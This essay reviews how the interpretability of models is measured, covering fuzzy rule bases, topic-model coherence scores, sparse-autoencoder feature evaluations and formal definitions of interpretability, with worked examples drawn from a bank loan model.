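In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built FuzzIC, a tool that computes a range of criteria from the literature for a given rule base. They then ran a user study to find out which criteria make a difference to people. Some captured characteristics that significantly improved interpretability in practice, while others had less influence than the researchers had expected.

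One reason not to add up all the criteria with equal weights is that the composite score could rise because a property readers hardly notice has improved, hiding a decline in one they need. Separate scores are also easier to check against people's answers. *Interpretability Indexes for Fuzzy Classification in Cognitive Systems* (Pota, Esposito and De Pietro, 2016), for example, proposes separate indexes for readability and semantic interpretability.

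The choice of criteria becomes more important when an algorithm optimises them. Christophe Marsala, who also worked on FuzzIC, coordinates a project, described in *Interpretable-by-design Fuzzy Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), to build interpretability metrics into the training of a fuzzy controller for a drone that flies over points of interest and takes pictures. The researchers also plan to have a panel of people assess both the metrics and the finished rules. Without the second assessment, they could end up with rules that score well only because the algorithm optimised the score.

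It may also be impossible to find one set of weights that suits everyone. Alonso, Magdalena and González Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used indices. The answers at first seemed completely different, but after comparing them carefully, they found some distinct user profiles. They concluded that a single numerical index would not be widely accepted, and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user's criteria.

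### Grounding words in the world

In *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems*, Nguyen and Alonso (2017) suggest examining the relation between a model and the part of the world its words describe, whereas earlier studies mainly examined the relation between a model and its user. They borrow the idea from mathematical logic, where a theory is a set of sentences and a model of the theory is a structure in which those sentences are true.

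For the bank, this could mean listing relationships that hold between real incomes, debts and defaults, and checking that the fuzzy system preserves them. People with high incomes earn more than people with medium incomes, so the fuzzy sets have to follow the same order. The list could also include monotonicity constraints, such as one on the effect of debts. Nguyen and Alonso include the inference procedure in their approach, so correctly ordered sets aren't enough if the system combines the rules in a way that reverses the effect.

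Such a check would catch a swap of "low" and "high", which the cointension test misses. It would not by itself catch the partition in which a medium income is 400,000, because multiplying every income by ten preserves their order. To rule that out, the bank would have to add facts about amounts, such as typical local incomes. Someone would also have to establish which relationships are true, as Pazzani and colleagues did when they decided which answers should count as signs of dementia.

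## Scoring the meaning of learned features

In a fuzzy system, a person chooses a label such as "low" before an algorithm adjusts its definition. With other models, an algorithm first finds patterns in a collection of texts or inside a neural network, and a person then has to decide what each pattern stands for. Researchers have developed automatic scores for how meaningful these patterns are and have compared some of the scores with people's answers.

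### Topics and word intrusion

A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. In one topic learned from New York Times articles, the most probable words include "film", "movie", "theater" and "director". The model doesn't label the topic, but a reader might call it "cinema and theatre".

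Suppose "film" has a probability of 4% in a topic about cinema and 0.1% in a topic about business. For an article that is 60% cinema and 40% business, the model predicts that "film" will make up 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 2.44% of the words. Researchers used to rate topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, which is high when the model assigns high probability to the words in unseen documents. This measures how well the model fits the texts, but not whether its topics make sense.

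*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion to measure whether a topic's words have a meaning in common. Each question combines the topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Most people easily find "apple" among five animals, but if the words have nothing in common, they can only guess. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, which would be about 17% if everyone guessed.

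One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

Chang and colleagues tested three types of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave unseen words about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential of the three. But people generally did worst with its topics and best with LDA's. Across all the models, those with better likelihood tended to get lower scores from people.

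Part of this result may come from the test itself. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one may seem to belong in the other, which makes the correlated model's intruders harder to find. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, also calculate that eight people per topic are too few for reliable comparisons. The experiment is still good evidence that researchers can't assume a model that fits the data better has more meaningful topics.

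The similarity of a topic's words in WordNet, the lexical database that Mahya and Fürnkranz used for rules, didn't predict people's answers well either. Its correlation with the topic's score was only 0.109.

### Scoring a topic by co-occurrence

Chang and colleagues suggested that a computer might simulate these human judgements. The usual method today is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high for words that often appear near each other. Let p(a) be the share of text windows, usually ten words long, that contain word a, and p(a, b) the share that contain both a and b. Then

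NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)).

The value is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever appear together. To score a topic, researchers combine the values for all pairs of its most probable words. Suppose a collection has 1,000 windows:

| Words | Windows with the first | Windows with the second | Windows with both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
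| film, director | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.35 |
| film, tax | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| basidia, hyphae | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For "film" and "director", p(a, b) is 0.02 and p(a)p(b) is 0.005, so the score is log 4 / −log 0.02 ≈ 0.35. "Basidia" and "hyphae", which are parts of fungi, get a perfect score because hardly anyone writes about one without the other, although few readers know either word.

Unlike a count of rules or nodes, the NPMI score depends on which words the model contains, so replacing "director" with "tax" lowers it. But it measures how writers use words, which is only indirect evidence of what readers understand. That evidence seemed good enough in 2014, when Lau and colleagues found that NPMI rose with both people's ratings of topics and their success at finding intruders. Researchers then adopted it as the standard way to compare topic models.

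### Neural topic models

The 2014 study used classical models such as LDA. Researchers have since built topic models from neural networks, and these usually score higher on NPMI. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better topics than earlier models. None included a systematic evaluation by people.

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by trying to spot an intruder word or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly scored best on NPMI. On Wikipedia, its average NPMI over the top five words was 0.256, compared with 0.156 for LDA. The human judgments were split, with D-VAE doing better on the intruder task and LDA on the ratings.

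For individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and people's scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts. Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of 50 topics and compared them as if each set came from a different model. When one set had a significantly better NPMI score, people's scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases. A related score that uses longer windows did better, but its lowest error rate was still 19%.

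These topics are among those where NPMI and people disagreed most:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (out of 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

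Part of the disagreement arises because some readers didn't know the words. People said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA, but in only 70% for D-VAE. A financial journalist, for example, would recognise the first topic in the table as the language of company earnings reports. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's scores improved substantially, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

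Neural models may also be unusually good at getting high scores, because many of them use word representations derived from the same kind of co-occurrence statistics as NPMI. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that such a model could produce high-scoring topics that don't help a user understand the collection well.

The table also shows a weakness in the human test. The second topic makes sense to anyone who knows the newspaper's property listings, where bedrooms, taxes and brokers appear together, yet only 23% of people found the intruder. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide whose understanding matters before they choose a test, even when the test uses people.

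### Sparse autoencoders

Language models pose a similar problem on a much larger scale. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The number at a given position in the list is often hard to interpret because it is high in unrelated contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Gao and colleagues made most of a network's own weights zero to get smaller circuits, whereas an SAE leaves the network unchanged. In the basic version, the features h and the reconstructed activations x̂ are

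h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. If the penalty works well, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal terminology.

Researchers often use the average number of active features per token, called L0, as a stand-in for interpretability. If an SAE has 65,000 features but only 60 are active for a token, someone studying what the network represents at that point has only those 60 to examine. Otero and Freitas similarly count only the conditions a model evaluates for one prediction. Earlier studies also found the most interpretable features in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.

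But a low L0 doesn't guarantee meaningful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an SAE with infinitely many features and an L0 of 1. It could have a separate feature for every possible list of activations, which would give perfect reconstructions but no insight into the network. The bank's "risk flag" similarly hid a whole network in one new term.

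A less extreme fault, called feature absorption, appears in real SAEs. Suppose one feature stands for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active for the word "pig", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature if the pig feature also carries the information about mammals. The mammal feature then means "mammals except pigs". This lowers L0, but a reader who labels that feature "mammals" will be wrong about pigs.

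Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, did slightly worse than other types on the usual trade-off between L0 and reconstruction, but substantially better on measures of how well an SAE separates independent concepts. This advantage grew with the number of features. A researcher who looked only at L0 and reconstruction would have rejected them. L0 still matters when comparing SAEs, because many of the other measures correlated strongly with it. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off between L0 and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

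### Descriptions written by a language model

An SAE can have far more features than people can examine, so researchers have automated both the naming and the checking. The method used in SAEBench has four steps:

1. A program runs the network on a large body of text and records where the feature is active.
2. A language model reads some of the passages where it is active and writes a description.
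3. The language model uses this description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature.
4. The program compares the predictions with the feature's actual activity.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as

Score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. Suppose a feature is active for words about snow, but the description is "winter weather". On 10 new passages, the language model might recognise all five about snow and wrongly include two about frost. The score is then 0.8.

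This version is called detection. In fuzzing, the language model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activations.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) classifies word intrusion as a test of whether a person can predict a model's output. Automated scoring is a similar test in which a language model replaces the person. It takes meaning into account more directly than L0 does, because a description about snow won't help predict when a feature for legal terms is active. But a low score may mean that the feature is meaningless, that the description is poor, or that the language model failed to apply the description.

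Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score features without describing them. They show a person or a language model four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. On 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation between people's accuracy and that of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 0.84. Another method takes less compute, using a much smaller model to measure how similar the passages that activate a feature are to one another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's accuracy.

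This is encouraging evidence that language models can stand in for people on the odd-one-out task. But the features came from a small network with 135 million parameters, and the people who did the task were the researchers themselves, who know what SAE features tend to look like.

### Features of a random network

Researchers usually hope these scores show that a feature reflects what the network learned, as well as that it is easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using networks that had learned little or nothing.

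They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, in one version and randomised them too in another. They also used the networks as they were before training. For each network, they trained SAEs on several layers, then had a language model describe and score 100 features per SAE.

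In many settings, the fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network usually starts with the same vector each time a given word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only for that word. One feature of a random network, for example, was active for the word "small". A language model can describe such a feature and predict its activations well, although the network can't use the word to do anything sensible.

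If the score is supposed to measure only how well a description fits a feature, then the feature for "small" is easy to interpret and deserves a high score. But then a high average score isn't evidence that the SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that these averages can't establish that SAEs find something more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more.

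They found a difference by measuring how many distinct tokens activate a feature. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that is active only for "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active for eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random networks. Some high-entropy features in trained networks still had good descriptions. Entropy was highest in the control, where features were active for unrelated tokens, so it doesn't measure meaning by itself and is useful only alongside a score for the description.

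Earlier evidence had been more favourable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores did distinguish trained from random networks with only one layer. Heap and colleagues found that the gap in scores between trained and random networks narrowed as models grew. Results from small networks were therefore a poor guide to the larger ones that researchers want to understand.

### Audits and repairs in 2026

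In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and instead fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it would be if the features were entirely random, but it shows that an SAE can score near 0.9 without fully learned features.

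They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, which Chanin had worked on. The automated interpretability score was highly repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check the score against artificial data with known features, because such data contain no language to describe.

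Two measures of how well SAEs separate concepts did badly in the audit, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained. Matryoshka SAEs had done well on these two measures in the earlier comparison, so that part of the case for them is weaker. They had also led on three others, including a measure of absorption, which the audit didn't cover.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a fault in the passages used for fuzzing tests whose results are stored on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features. Passages that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token is almost always marked. It is rarely marked in the other passages. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked can therefore do well without using the description.

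Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, this rule was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%. A rule that uses only the number of marks, and so doesn't depend on their placement, was 96.9% accurate.

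The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it would have led to a wrong answer. But a high score on such passages isn't enough to show that a description is good, because a program can score high without reading the description.

Chen fixed the simulation passages by cutting them at random points, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. On 49 features, one commercial model's predictions then correlated at 0.331 with the actual activity. When Chen gave it descriptions of other features instead, the correlation fell to 0.013. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, though the predictions leave most of the variation in activity unexplained. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

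According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of texts and examples changed scores more than the type of SAE did. Even a corrected score is therefore hard to compare across studies that used different texts.

### Scores carried over to new models

For both topic models and SAEs, researchers checked a score on one kind of model and then used it on another. Lau and colleagues compared NPMI with people's judgements of topics from classical models. Of the 40 later papers on neural topic models, 26 used NPMI, and none included a systematic evaluation by people.

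Researchers developed simulation for individual neurons in language models and later applied it to SAE features. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing partly because earlier work had shown that it correlates with simulation, so they were relying on one automatic score to support another. People have since tested SAE features, but only on a small scale. Paulo and Belrose examined 56 features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test in which three people used descriptions to decide which of two texts activated a feature. With the best method, they were right for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This result supports the descriptions but doesn't show whether an automatic score would have ranked them correctly.

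More tests with people would not have exposed the problem with random networks, because a person, like a language model, would find a feature that is active only for "small" easy to predict and would give it a high score. To find out whether the feature reflects learning, researchers need to compare it with a random network as well as test it with people.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends showing people explanations, asking them to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation. The review acknowledges that such studies are expensive and that the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in the subject, or vice versa. A mycologist and a crowdworker, for example,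 could give the topic about fungi very different scores.

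## Whether a general formal measure of meaning is possible

Constraints, fuzzy partitions and feature descriptions each let a score account for meaning in one kind of model. Some researchers want a single definition of interpretability that covers every kind of model and user. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue for one in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They reject Kevin Murphy's claim, in a 2023 textbook, that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will.

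### The argument from user relativity

Rüping gives several reasons why the same model can be clear to one person and obscure to another, none of which we can learn by examining the model. Users differ in education and in their experience with box plots, vector spaces and formal logic, and they tend to find familiar things easier to understand. Someone who has used a method for years may have learned to recognise when a few extreme values have spoiled its results, and would lose that advantage by switching to a more accurate method.

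Whether a formula makes sense also depends on what its variables represent. A doctor may see no sense in 0.5 × blood pressure − 1.2 × heart rate, whereas anyone recognises distance divided by time as speed. Rüping concluded that nobody had found a general way to define and optimise interpretability, "other than by shifting the whole responsibility to the user".

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin ties interpretability to the domain. As Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe her definition, an interpretable model is one whose form obeys the constraints of its application and domain. They object that such a model may be clear to engineers and specialists but not to anyone else. They adopt a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

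Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context),

where the context includes the reader's background knowledge. For example, people who look at a diagram of a decision tree tend to pick the feature at the top as the most important one, which isn't always right. The diagram hides nothing, but the readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sokol and Vogt decline to recommend a fixed list of properties because the right ones depend on the audience and the application.

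On this view, it is better to survey experts, because they can use everything they know about a model's terms without anyone having to list it first. This is a strong argument against any score computed from the model alone. But a survey's results depend on who takes part. Rüping notes that some fields have rival schools of experts, so a panel from one school might approve a model that another would find confusing.

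Rüping also describes a study that supports formal measures. Psychologists had recorded how children explain where the sun goes at night, from "it moves down to the ground" to "the earth goes round the sun". Morik and Mühlenbrock translated these explanations into logical rules. They found that how often children gave each explanation was related to the complexity of the rules and the number of revisions needed to get from one explanation to another. A formal count can therefore reflect something about how people think, at least once researchers have written down the concepts people use.

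### Evidence and interpretation

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence from the model and the meaning people give it. For a model M with input x and prediction ŷ, the evidence is

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M),

where ξ is a method of extracting information, such as reading off a model's weights. The explanation is

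E = g(e, x, ŷ, M),

where g is the interpretation, the function that gives the evidence its meaning.

In the example from Sokol and Vogt, the tree diagram is the evidence and "the top feature matters most" is the interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model works, and plausible if it convinces the user. This misreading of the tree is plausible but not always faithful.

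In these terms, size measures cover only the evidence, and a decision tree that splits on variables V17 and V42 is evidence that most readers have no interpretation for.

However, meaning may still be measurable on this account. Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about the model, which should be testable. If a loan officer believes the top feature matters most, a researcher can change that feature and see how often the prediction changes. Someone who wants a formal measure can accept the division and try to write g down. Rizzo and colleagues say they know of no metric that can quantify explainability yet, which is a weaker claim than Murphy's.

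### Four definitions applied to one model

Suppose a bank's model first computes a, which is 1 if debts exceed 10,000 and 0 otherwise, and b, which is 1 if income is below 30,000 and 0 otherwise. It then predicts default if a and b are both 1.

**Improving a target model.** In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), Dhurandhar and colleagues define interpretability by how much it helps a target model, which can be a person or another program. Let e be the target's expected error before it receives some information and e′ its expected error afterwards. The procedure that supplied the information is δ-interpretable if

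e′ ≤ δe.

The inputs are the target, the information, the cases to judge and a way to measure error. If a loan officer misjudges 20 of 100 applicants without knowing the bank's rule and 12 after learning it, the condition holds for δ = 0.6.

A great advantage of this definition is that nobody has to describe the officer's concepts. It can also apply to highly skilled people. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which concepts found in a model helped even chess grandmasters improve. But improving is different from understanding. An officer who already used the bank's rule would understand it perfectly and make as many errors as before, so δ could be no lower than 1. And an accurate rule about digits of the application number could reduce the officer's errors even if the officer had no idea why it worked.

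**Aligning learned and human concepts.** *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), by Marconato, Passerini and Teso, compares the variables a model has learned with the concepts a person uses. It defines alignment causally, by what happens to the learned variables when we change one human concept and leave the others alone. The two sets are aligned if each learned variable responds to only one concept and, on average, moves in a consistent direction as that concept increases. Applying this definition requires the learned variables, the person's concepts, and an account of how the data depend on those concepts.

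In the bank's model, a responds only to debts and b only to income. If the model had instead learned a′ = debts − income, a change in income would affect both a′ and b, and an officer who called a′ "debts" would misunderstand it. Alignment rules out this kind of confusion, but it doesn't cover how the model combines the learned variables.

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), Tull and colleagues represent a model as a diagram in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the variables passed between them. An interpretation assigns human concepts to some or all of the boxes and wires. The framework therefore takes as input both a model divided into parts and the concepts assigned to those parts.

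The bank's model has three boxes, two for the threshold tests and one for "both". Its wires carry debts, income, a, b and the prediction, and an officer can name them all. If a neural network computed a from scanned bank statements, the officer could still call that wire "heavily indebted", but could not name most of what happens inside the box. This analysis identifies which parts have a meaning, but the meanings themselves come from the dictionary.

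**Reaching the same results.** Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable for a user if the two reach the same results by their own reasoning. Let m be the model, h a function that represents the user, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The inputs are m, h and τ. For the bank, τ translates a = 1 as "heavily indebted", b = 1 as "poorly paid" and the model's positive prediction as "will default". An officer who expects default only from people with both problems agrees with the model on all four combinations. An officer who expects default from everyone who is heavily indebted agrees on three, so the model is only partially interpretable to that officer.

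What the condition measures depends on what h represents. If h is the officer's opinion about who will default, the condition measures agreement with existing knowledge, or justifiability. If h is the officer's forecast of the model's output, the condition measures comprehension. An officer who understands the rule but considers it too lenient would fail the first test and pass the second. In the main example of the 2025 paper, the user works out whether a number is even and compares the answer with the model's, which is a test of the first kind. In the later paper on symmetries, the criterion is whether the user can build a mental model that predicts the outputs, which is closer to the second.

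### Right predictions with the wrong concepts

An officer can also predict every output while misunderstanding the concepts. Suppose τ swaps the labels, so that a = 1 becomes "poorly paid" and b = 1 becomes "heavily indebted". The model predicts default only when a and b are both 1, so the officer still predicts its output correctly for all four combinations.

Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example in which the words for "zero" and "one" are swapped. They require a word and its translation to apply to the same objects, but acknowledge that the model and data may still allow several translations. Choosing between them takes more information, such as a list of applicants the officer has already called heavily indebted.

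Even a list may not be enough. If every heavily indebted applicant on it is also poorly paid, and everyone else is neither, the officer's labels fit a and b equally well. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them.

Checking every input is also impractical. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking combinations of concepts instead, and ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. This works if the concepts include everything that affects the prediction. If the bank's model also used the applicant's postcode, checking only a and b could miss its effect.

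### The 2026 versions

The paper on symmetries sets four conditions for a model to be interpretable: the user can predict its outputs, it keeps only the relevant information, its concepts mean the same as the user's, and the user can reason about its form. To illustrate the last condition, Barbiero and colleagues use a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. They imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums and a researcher who can also reason with a function that has a bend in it. The model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, because no weighted sum reproduces its output.

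Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, develop this approach into a procedure for deriving measures and model designs from assumptions about a user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to reason, they propose three requirements:

- If a change increases a concept according to the user, it must increase it in the model.
- If a change leaves all the shared concepts the same, it must leave the prediction the same.
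- The model must combine concepts in a way the user can reason about.

Each requirement becomes a formula that equals 0 when the model satisfies it, so a researcher can use it to score a finished model or as a penalty during training. For example, for a user who thinks in terms of linear relationships, the third formula is the second derivative of the prediction with respect to the concepts. The paper doesn't require models to be sparse, and quotes Rudin's remark that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others.

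The bank's model satisfies the second requirement, because changing someone's postcode affects neither a nor b. Whether it satisfies the first depends on how we record the officer's concept. The officer will say that someone who owes 15,000 is more indebted than someone who owes 11,000, but a is 1 for both, which violates the requirement. If we record only whether the officer calls each of them heavily indebted, the officer gives the same answer for both, and this pair no longer violates the requirement.

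### Writing down the user's concepts

The formal definitions of concepts assume that someone can record what a user means. Rüping argues that this may not be possible, because people often can't put their knowledge into words. Experienced drivers know how to react on the road but could hardly write a complete model of driving, so instructors correct students in particular situations instead.

A user's inability to define a concept is less of a problem than it seems, because researchers can record the concept from examples. The procedure in *The Standard Interpretable Model* can use pairs of cases that the user has ranked. A loan officer who can't define "heavily indebted" can still say which of two applicants is more heavily indebted.

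It is harder to record what a user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues take this as given in the example with the student and the researcher. But the model has only four input combinations, which a real student could memorise. To find out what the student can do, we would have to run the kind of test the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Users also learn new concepts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a model may contain structure that people have no words for yet. A measure based on today's vocabulary would count that structure as uninterpretable, even if a short explanation and a new term would make it clear. In a survey, researchers can instead teach participants the term and then test them.

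### One formula for many users

Both sides agree that interpretability depends on the user. The formal definitions by Barbiero's group score a model and a user together, s(m, u). The same formula applies to every user, but a model's score can vary from one user to another, so the definitions don't conflict with Rüping's examples. Barbiero and colleagues compare choosing assumptions about a user to choosing Euclid's postulates, where different choices lead to different but consistent geometries.

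A bank still has to decide whose score to use. Suppose officers can predict 95% of model A's outputs and applicants 60%, while for model B the figures are 85% and 80%. A is better for the officers, but B has the higher average across the two groups (82.5% versus 77.5%). The definitions don't determine how much the applicants should count. A survey wouldn't settle this either, since someone would have to choose the participants and decide how to combine their answers.

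The number of user descriptions needed matters more to the dispute. If one description predicts how well most loan officers understand a model, a formal measure could save the bank many surveys. If each officer needs a different description, recording them all may take as much work as asking the officers about the models directly.

### Moving meaning into the inputs

The objection to size measures was that we can replace a model's features without changing the score. A measure s(m, K) avoids this by scoring the model m against K, a written record of what the user means. If we replace debts and income with digits of the application number, the digits will not match the applicants whom K lists as heavily indebted or poorly paid, and the score can fall. For this reason, Barbiero and colleagues object that decision trees and linear models assume, without checking, that their input features match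 the user's concepts.

A critic can reply that the score now depends entirely on K. If a careless clerk labelled everyone from one district as heavily indebted, a model that learned the mistake would score well. The formula compares the model only with K, so it can't show whether K matches what readers mean.

This is true, but accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on labels that someone recorded, and few people conclude that accuracy is meaningless. The difference is that the bank can check the label "defaulted" against its payment records, while it can check "heavily indebted" only against how the model's readers use the phrase. The quality of the measure therefore depends on how well the people who supplied K match the people who will read the model. If the loan officers labelled the applicants themselves, putting their judgement into K is a gain, because others can inspect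 and dispute it. If a researcher guessed what the officers mean, the original objection still applies.

### Translating surveys into heuristics

As a middle way, Bibal and Frénay propose turning survey results into heuristics that an algorithm can optimise. Virgolin and colleagues did this for mathematical formulas, but all four inputs to their heuristic were counts.

To include meaning, researchers would have to add inputs that depend on it, such as the share of a model's terms that users say they know. Suppose a survey of loan officers led to this score for the percentage of a rule list's outputs they can predict:

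S = 70 − 2n + 30k,

where n is the number of conditions and k the share of familiar terms. A list with five conditions and only familiar terms scores 90. If half the terms are unfamiliar, it scores 75, the same as a list of familiar terms with 12.5 conditions. The officers' answers would determine how many extra conditions a familiar vocabulary is worth, which researchers otherwise have to guess. For applicants, the same terms would have a different k and the weights might differ too.

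Bibal and Frénay's own distinction between models and representations creates a difficulty for the proposal. A score fitted to people's answers about tree diagrams may be wrong for the same trees printed as text. Researchers would have to choose one representation before the survey and use it again when they show people the finished model.

Optimisation is also a harder test of the score than the survey was. An algorithm that tries thousands of rule lists may find one that scores well because of a gap in the formula, such as a list that combines familiar terms in a senseless way. Automatic scores for topics and network features have already proved unreliable on models unlike those researchers first checked them on. A second survey, on the models the algorithm selects, would reveal such gaps, and researchers could use the answers to improve the formula.

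### Learning a measure from one user

Virgolin and other colleagues later fitted the measure to individuals in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (2021). While their program searches for accurate formulas, the user repeatedly compares two candidates and picks the less complex one. These choices train a neural network to estimate how interpretable a formula is for that user, and the program selects the pairs for which the network's estimates are most uncertain. The program then searches for formulas that are both accurate and interpretable by this estimate.

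In experiments with 61 participants on two datasets, the estimates could differ greatly between users. Participants also tended to prefer the formulas found this way over those found with measures that weren't personalised. These results support Rüping's view that interpretability is subjective, but they weaken his reason for giving up on surveys as a practical measure, because a few quick comparisons can guide a search through many models.

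The user never has to write down any concepts, which avoids one of the main difficulties with the formal definitions. But the network can learn about meaning only if its inputs identify the features. If they do, and an officer always rejects formulas that use digits of the application number, the network can learn to avoid those formulas. What it learns still wouldn't apply to a new dataset with different features.

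Preferences are also a doubtful guide to understanding. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* cites findings that people favour simpler explanations over more likely ones. A measure trained on preferences could give high scores to formulas that users like but misread. Asking users to predict a formula's output would take longer but would give the network better information.

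### Results that would count for each side

A direct test would use several models of the same size. Loan officers would label applicants for each concept, and researchers would use the labels to compute a formal score for each model. Other loan officers would then try to predict the models' outputs for new applicants. If the score predicted these officers' errors well, and also did so in medicine and other fields, that would be strong evidence for a general measure. If officers who gave the same labels differed widely in how well they understood the models, the recorded concepts would be leaving out something important.

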